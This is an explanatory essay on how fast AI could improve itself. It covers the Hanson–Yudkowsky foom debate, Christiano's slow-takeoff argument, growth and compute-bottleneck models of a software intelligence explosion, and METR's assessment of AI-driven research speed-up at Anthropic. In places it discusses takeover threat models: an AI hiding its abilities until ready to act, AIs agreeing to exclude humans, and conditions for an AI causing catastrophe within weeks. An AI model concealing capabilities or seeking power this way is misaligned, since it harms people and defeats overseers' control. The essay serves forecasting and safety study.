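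Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always appear in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. He argued that the AI projects of 2008 were incompatible because their designers were visionaries and academics, who gain little from following a standard, whereas commercial developers would want to use one another's work. He also thought that a mind's ability depends mostly on its content, the huge stock of particular things it knows, and less on its architecture, or basic design. If so, a project with a brilliant new architecture would still need what everyone else had learned.

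Hanson estimated that twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, and he considered this nowhere near enough for an AI to overtake the world. There are nearly ten billion people, so an AI that starts at the level of one person needs about 33 doublings to match all of them. This may set the bar too high, since no conqueror has ever had to outproduce the whole world. But if every doubling needs a major discovery, Yudkowsky's scenario would require a lot of them.

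Yudkowsky's case depends less on speed than his talk of weeks suggests. He wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that organisations have kept secrets for two years.

Katja Grace, who later ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that secrecy would pay. If the inventor of writing had kept it secret to gather all the world's knowledge and rule everyone else, the inventor would have had only one person's notes to read, while people who shared a writing system could read everyone's. Grace also observed that the distance from today's AI to human-level AI is huge, but that this gives no reason to expect people to cross it in one leap. To dominate when others are close behind, a project needs to jump further ahead than any human inventor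 ever has. The one exception she allowed was an AI that became as productive as the rest of the world within a few days, which could probably stop its rivals however close they were.

Her point about secrecy applies less well to the way companies now sell AI. Unlike the secretive inventor of writing, a developer can let millions of people use its model over the internet and learn from what goes wrong while keeping the model on its own computers, and it can read everything its rivals publish without publishing anything itself.

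### How the predictions have turned out

In 2023 a reader went back through the book and scored the side predictions that events had tested by then.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, computer copies of human brains or AI that people design? | Probably brain copies | Designed AI | Yudkowsky |
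| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does AI progress depend more on computing power or on better algorithms? | Computing power and content | Algorithms | Hanson |

The reader put Hanson somewhat ahead overall, mainly because of the last question. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson had written that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale. This describes the following decade well. In 2012, researchers transformed image recognition by training a large neural network, which was an old idea, on graphics chips. For years afterwards, the computing power used for the largest systems doubled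 about every six months. Algorithms mattered too, since only some methods could exploit the extra power, but a small project with ordinary computers would not have come close to matching the leading systems.

Hanson's prediction about standards has also held up well. Developers have converged on the transformer, a type of neural network that now handles text, images and speech, so an improvement for one use often helps with the others. Engineers can connect a language model to a model that processes images, and they can merge two models by averaging their internal numbers if both started from the same original model.

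This last condition partly supports Yudkowsky. Engineers cannot simply average two models that different companies trained separately, and developers usually train each new large model from scratch. They usually transfer knowledge from one model to another by training the second on the first one's answers. In nearly all these cases, people do the sharing, by publishing a method or releasing a model. Hanson correctly predicted how an AI industry of human researchers would behave, but this does not show how AIs would behave if they did the research.

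On two other questions, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was clearly right. Hanson thought an AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge, and large language models do learn from a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do a hard job such as biological research could also learn many others. A single language model can now write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which supports his view.

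Events since 2023 have given some support to both men's arguments. Tufa Labs' result on ARC-AGI-3 is the kind of catching up that Hanson would expect. But leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which reduces the leaks his argument relied on. Their models also do some of the research, so a company can use its own product to improve its next one, as UberTool planned to do.

### AlphaGo Zero

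AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in three days, reopened the argument in 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the program played better because it used none of what people had learned about Go, so accumulated human knowledge was no protection against a rapid rise in ability. He also argued that a single laboratory, Google's DeepMind, had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system, although Hanson's theory implied that it would need many components from other companies. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

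Hanson answered that he had always expected small teams to make occasional leaps in a single product. He doubted that a simple system could be good at a very wide range of tasks, and a program that plays one game is little evidence either way.

Hanson has the stronger argument here about general ability. A Go program can easily play millions of games against itself, and the rules always determine who won. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a more complicated game with hidden information, began by imitating human players. But parts of AI research resemble Go. A computer can measure whether a new program runs faster or a new training method gives a higher score, so an AI could practise these tasks without human examples. The main difference from Go is that each large experiment takes time and expensive chips.

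In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he still felt that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, had been. He thought Go programs had improved abruptly because few people had been investing in them. If so, jumps should become rarer as investment in a field grows and more people look for the intermediate steps.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

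Paul Christiano later argued Hanson's side on different grounds. Hanson had expected brain copies to come first, while Christiano based his argument on the kind of AI that companies were building. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky.

Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling within four years before it ever doubles within one. It currently doubles about every 25 years. Annual growth would therefore rise from about 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%. People would see that something extraordinary was happening and have time to test weaker systems and pass laws. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

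He reasons that whenever somebody can build an impressive machine, somebody could have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. Likewise, before an AI is very good at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that helps a little. Each will speed up progress somewhat, so the last step will not be a sudden jump.

He also answers the chimpanzee example. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve their abilities in both. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire any salespeople. Its sales will soar when it hires some, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they would already have made any easy change that made those systems ten times better.

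Yudkowsky disputes both the prediction and the reasoning. He argues that regulation could keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, out of the economy until it was too late to matter, and that a dangerous AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. More fundamentally, he thinks a smooth trend in one measure can produce a sudden change in another. The essay's example is an AI whose intelligence triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but everything changes when it goes from 66 to 200. Yudkowsky also replies that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

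Christiano's response to the argument about measures is fair. If economic output and test scores are the wrong things to look at, Yudkowsky should name a better measure, and Christiano will predict gradual change in that too. The essay mostly sides with Christiano. It argues that AI was already helping programmers a little at the time, so the feedback loop had begun without an explosion, and that anyone who predicts a sudden jump soon needs positive evidence for it. This is a good reason to expect a gradual start, but a weaker reason to expect the whole process to be gradual, because the loop was still very weak and people did nearly all the work.

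The two men struggled to find something to bet on, since both expected steady progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which Yudkowsky thought AI was somewhat more likely to win soon. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That counts slightly in his favour, although surprisingly fast progress is weak evidence about whether one developer will outpace the others.

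Even if takeoff is slow for the world as a whole, it could still produce a single winner. While the economy doubles every year, the best AI systems might improve much faster, so even a lead of a few months could be large. Christiano's argument makes it likely that people will get a warning, but they would still have to act on it.

### General AI as a network of agents

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a general AI would consist of. Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's most likely scenario as a large population of AIs with different specialities, which trade knowledge and skills. Together they can do more than any person, but none of them can alone. Yudkowsky thought this as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He argued that any AI able to do real research in biology would need abilities useful for almost everything else.

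In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues revived a version of Hanson's picture. They proposed that general AI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of which is general by itself. To write a report on a company, for example, one agent might find the accounts, another analyse them and a third check the result. Such a network could become more capable whenever somebody added a new agent or improved the way the agents worked together. It might pass the human level even if no single agent did, and tests of individual models would not detect this.

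The evidence so far is mixed. The leading models are broad, as Yudkowsky expected, rather than specialized, as Hanson expected. Yet some of the most impressive results come from large teams, including one of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

But those agents all worked for OpenAI. A network hinders a takeover by one AI only if its members have different owners or different goals. Ten thousand copies of one model under one company's control are closer to UberTool than to an economy. If the agents belong to many companies, none of them can easily dominate, but nobody may be able to switch off the whole network.

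### Does sharing last once AI does the research?

AI development since 2008 has been closer to what Hanson expected than to Yudkowsky's original picture of a small project that overtakes the world from a basement. Progress has needed enormous computing power and the work of thousands of people, and good ideas have spread quickly.

But his evidence comes from research by people. Ideas leak between companies because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to their friends. If AI did the research inside a company, some of these leaks would stop, because an AI has no career that depends on publishing and its copies do not leave to join a competitor. But rivals could still train their models on the leader's answers or steal the model itself, and similar AIs working on similar problems might make the same discoveries independently. Every developer would also still need chips from outside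 suppliers.

In Yudkowsky's calculation about Engelbart, a company that produces 1% of the advances it uses gains only 0.5% from a tool that makes it 50% better at producing them. If the company produced 60% of them, the same tool would speed up its overall progress by 30%, and rivals would get none of this gain unless the results leaked. In Hanson's terms, cumulative advantage would rise while information leaks may be falling. We can't tell from the past record of sharing which effect will be larger, because that depends on how much of a developer's progress comes from its own AI and how long it can keep the results to itself.

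Even if AIs always shared their advances with one another, people might not be safe. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that humans will keep up with AIs. Developers can copy a better algorithm between machines but not into a human brain. He thought that AIs with no concern for people would easily agree to exclude them. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would put those institutions at risk.

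## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's growth equations left out diminishing returns. Economists have since built models that include them and have tried to estimate how strong they are. Most of these models hold the number of computer chips fixed. A company can use better software in its next research project almost at once, but chip factories and data centres take years to build, so runaway self-improvement would probably begin with software. Writers call this a software intelligence explosion.

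### The basic model

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, for example the number of AI researchers that a given set of computers can run. Let R stand for all the research that has gone into the software so far. In the simplest model,

S = R^r

Economists call the exponent r the returns to research. It is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. Doubling research makes the software four times as good if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

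As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the speed of research depends on how many AI researchers the computers can run:

dR/dt = cS

where c is a constant. Each improvement now adds researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile, the number of researchers has doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

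2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5, and an endless series of them would take about 46 months in total. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

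| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times better | Time until it is about a million times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls acceleration "foom" and deceleration "fizzle". Software can still improve a lot during a fizzle. Even at r = 0.8, it becomes a thousand times better in 12 years.

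The threshold at r = 1 resembles the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. But a reactor goes through its generations in a fraction of a second, whereas software takes months to double, so a small difference in r matters much less at first. At r = 1.05, software takes 52 months to become a thousand times better, and at r = 0.95 it takes 71 months. So steady growth for several years, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely, is quite possible in this model if r is close to 1.

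### Why the model fails before it reaches infinity

At r = 1.25, the equations imply that software becomes infinitely good after 46 months. This cannot happen, and the model becomes unrealistic long before then. The sixth doubling would take three months, about as long as a large training run takes today, and the twentieth would take 13 days.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. Computers also have physical limits, so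 r must eventually fall below 1.

An explosion could still be dangerous despite these limits. Ten doublings might give an AI a decisive advantage, and they could all happen before r fell below 1. The model does not show how many doublings are possible.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a more detailed version. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their equation,

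dS/dt = S^(1−β) E^λ

E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how much harder discoveries become as software improves. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Chan and colleagues use average published values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

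A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work, and other economists assume that λ is at most 1. The timing depends on λ as well as r. With a λ of 1 and the same r, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, which is still very quick.

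### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Suppose the computing power needed for a given test score halves every year, while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Software efficiency then doubles twice each time the number of researchers doubles, so r is about 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early estimate of this kind for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), putting r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used data on computer vision to estimate it at 1.2. A case study of chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, gave a value below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on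 the falling cost of running AI models.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
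| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes similar estimates for four areas of software, including reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The middle estimate for each area is above 1, but none of the differences from 1 is statistically significant.

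The estimate for language models looks the most favourable to an explosion, but its data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022. They estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, while computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff grew 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. Two reasonable ways of measuring effort therefore give values on opposite sides of the threshold for the same kind of AI.

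The second method has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

Other errors make the estimates of r too high. Chan and colleagues note that software improved while computing power was growing quickly, and that some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, greatly outperforms older designs when developers have a lot of computing power, but only slightly when they have little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, discoveries like this might help less than the historical record suggests.

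### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have given too little evidence for an extraordinary claim, that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that abilities often grow more slowly than the resources used to improve them. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength.

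The first part of this argument does not rule out an explosion, because r already takes diminishing returns into account. In the case of chips, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more research effort, progress would have accelerated even though each discovery was getting harder. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as labour, so r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew.

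Chan and colleagues also point out that an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to increase a hundredfold. If AI did all the research, efficiency improvements at the present pace could produce the same increase in months or years. Human science has never had a workforce that grew this quickly, so we can infer little from its slowdowns about what would happen with one that did.

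Thorstad's point about abilities is harder to answer. The growth models usually measure software by its efficiency, and a model that needs a tenth of the compute to run is not ten times as intelligent. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. But one very intelligent researcher may contribute more than many ordinary ones, which would raise r. They say there is very little data on how intelligence affects research.

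These replies show that diminishing returns would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, but not that one will happen. Thorstad is right that nobody should assume one will happen without evidence.

### More researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, has tried to account for the difference between the number of researchers and their ability. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

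His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers must cover more tasks.

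Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with METR's measurements of how long people took to do 96 tasks. He finds that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

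The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is only 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only the return for capability was.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and his model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The capability estimate also assumes that METR's tasks resemble real AI research and that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back an explosion is more robust, since it held in 80% of cases.

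### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if each needs about as much computing power as today's systems. A workforce of this size would have far more ideas than it could test.

Economists often represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. If L is research labour and K is the computing power available for research, the speed of research with equal weights is

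F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, whichever is scarcer limits progress.

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Suppose L and K both start at 1, so F is also 1, and computing power stays fixed. Doubling the labour raises the speed to 1.33, and ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and the speed approaches 2, so even a million superintelligent researchers would not double the speed of progress.

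The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, the highest possible speed is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting speed. This is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, but 32 at 0.83 and 512 at 0.9. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives a similar figure for 0.83, with unlimited superintelligent labour making software progress about 30 times as fast. Any ceiling on speed prevents a mathematical explosion if discoveries get harder, because research can't keep speeding up to compensate. But at 30 times the normal speed, a year of progress takes 12 days, so a bottleneck could prevent an explosion and still allow a dangerous burst.

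Some historical evidence counts against an elasticity as low as 0.5. Since 2012, the computing power of AI companies has grown much faster than their research staff. If the two were such poor substitutes, staff would have become the bottleneck and extra chips would have been almost useless, yet the companies keep buying more. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments at nearly full scale. Training runs have grown as well, so a company today may not be able to run many more such experiments than it could ten years ago.

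In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether computing power and labour are good substitutes, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

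Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they looked at computing power itself. At that value, enough AI labour could overcome the bottleneck, and an explosion would be possible. When they looked at large experiments, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

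The two estimates conflict because the price of computing and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. Computing became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as expected if computing can replace labour. But the leading models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

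Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The first estimate has better data, but it should not have changed so much when they took the size of training runs into account.

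Ho and Whitfill also consider a case between the two, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Extra labour always helps, but its effect is weighted by its share of research effort. If that share is one-third, an explosion requires r to be above 3. None of their central estimates meets this condition, including the 1.89 for language models.

The disagreement depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can test an idea with a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full run. People already use small experiments this way to some extent. Whitfill and Wu show that doing so doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, as long as AI is no better at it than people are. If AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments, a fixed number of chips will support more and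 more research. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible but say more data are needed.

Besides computing power, human labour could hold back progress if AI can do only some parts of research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, models can instead learn from their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, but fields like biology depend more on slow real-world experiments.

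### Luuk's simulation of a fast takeover

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that slow experiments would prevent most fast catastrophes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists conditions that would together be enough for a superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

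1. The AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or can get it quickly.
3. It can quickly turn this knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. Its knowledge and control are enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. It quickly uses them to do so.

Luuk concentrates on how quickly the AI could meet the second and third conditions. In his simulation, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time. Some improve its abilities and make new hypotheses available, but most are useless. Intelligence is the probability p that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share q of the hypotheses is useful, the agent's chance of picking a useful one is p + (1−p)q. The speed-up from greater intelligence is therefore

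M = [p₁ + (1−p₁)q] / [p₂ + (1−p₂)q]

where p₁ belongs to the more intelligent agent and p₂ to the less intelligent one. Luuk's main comparison is between a superintelligent agent with p = 0.9 and a regular one with p = 0.1. If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works well too. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, the speed-up cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

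He ran six scenarios. In the digital ones a test takes one unit of time, and in the physical ones it takes 100. Two scenarios add chokepoints, steps that need outside approval and take much longer than an ordinary test.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses added per real one | Time for regular agent | Time for superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
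| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk concludes that people who expect a fast takeover face a dilemma. Intelligence gives little advantage if the remaining problems are easy, and although it gives a larger one if they are hard, the necessary tests still take a long time in the physical world. Even a perfect agent, which always picks the best hypothesis, needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario without chokepoints, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. In the digital world, chokepoints slow the superintelligent agent nearly fivefold but the regular agent only 1.6-fold, because the regular agent already wastes most of its time.

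Much of this follows from Luuk's assumptions. The ceiling of 9 exists because he set the regular agent's intelligence at 0.1, and the simulation doesn't show that this is the right value for people. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one whose p was 0.009, the speed-up in the physical scenario was 55. The gap between 902 and 9.4 arises because the perfect agent runs about nine tests in either world and Luuk made each physical test 100 times as long.

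The model's most important assumption is that intelligence cannot make a test faster, and Luuk calls it the strongest in the model. A superintelligent AI might invent cheaper tests, test many hypotheses at once or use theory to make some tests unnecessary. Luuk replies that the AI would have to test these new methods too. But he accepts that later tests could then become much faster, and that his simulation does not allow for this. If each of nine tests halved the time the next one took, they would take about 200 units in total instead of 900.

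The agent's intelligence also stays the same throughout each run. Luuk treats the new hypotheses that become available as a small-scale version of self-improvement, but the agent never gets better at choosing between them and never makes copies of itself. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and is more useful as an argument about what a superintelligence could do afterwards. Luuk accepts that an AI could move fast if everything it needed was digital, and AI research is mostly digital.

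### What the models leave to measurement

The models show which quantities matter but can't determine their values. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion happens, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten.

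Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should now run experiments. A company could randomly give groups of researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also take methods that work in small training runs and check how often they work in large ones, although only a few companies can afford to do this at full scale. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

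Better estimates of r would not show whether one AI could outpace all the others, because none of these models includes a rival. If r is above 1, every developer could speed up at once, and the effect on the leader's margin would depend on how quickly the others get the same improvements. If r is below 1, AI's growth would slow after automation, but AI could still become far more capable than people over a few decades, so a low r would not make people safe.

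## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth models depend on numbers that AI companies rarely publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence so far on how much AI speeds up its own development.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. They also received scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates matter because a model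 can help to build its successor before the public knows it exists. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because it thought this information could help other developers go faster. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of what follows.

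### How much faster?

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI designed the index so that a model can keep gaining points on hard tests after it has mastered the easy ones. Anthropic's version includes some internal tests.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so a year at the new pace brought about as much progress as two years at the old one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about, for example, how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

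An earlier calculation by Anthropic shows how much such estimates can depend on the chosen starting point. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated that growth had become 1.9 times as fast if the period of faster growth began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next Opus model. METR had more models to work with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

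The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds no acceleration on one of its four measures of AI capability.

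After also weighing the redacted evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

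### Why 45 times as much code is not 45 times the progress

Anthropic's own figures are much larger. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

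But besides writing code, researchers choose questions, interpret results and wait for experiments to finish. Thomas Kwa of METR took this into account when he estimated what an eightfold rise in code would mean, in a note published in July (METR, 2026). The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Kwa starts with a researcher who spent half of the working day on code before AI arrived. Let C be the amount of code the researcher produces and N the amount of everything else. In his simplest model, the value of the work is

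V = √(C × N)

If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, V rises by √8, or about 2.8. The researcher is therefore 2.8 times as productive.

Experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the speed of progress is roughly

L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is the speed of the researchers and K is the computing power available for experiments. This is similar to the case in the growth models where labour and computing power have an elasticity of 1. If K stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast produce progress that is only about 1.8 times as fast.

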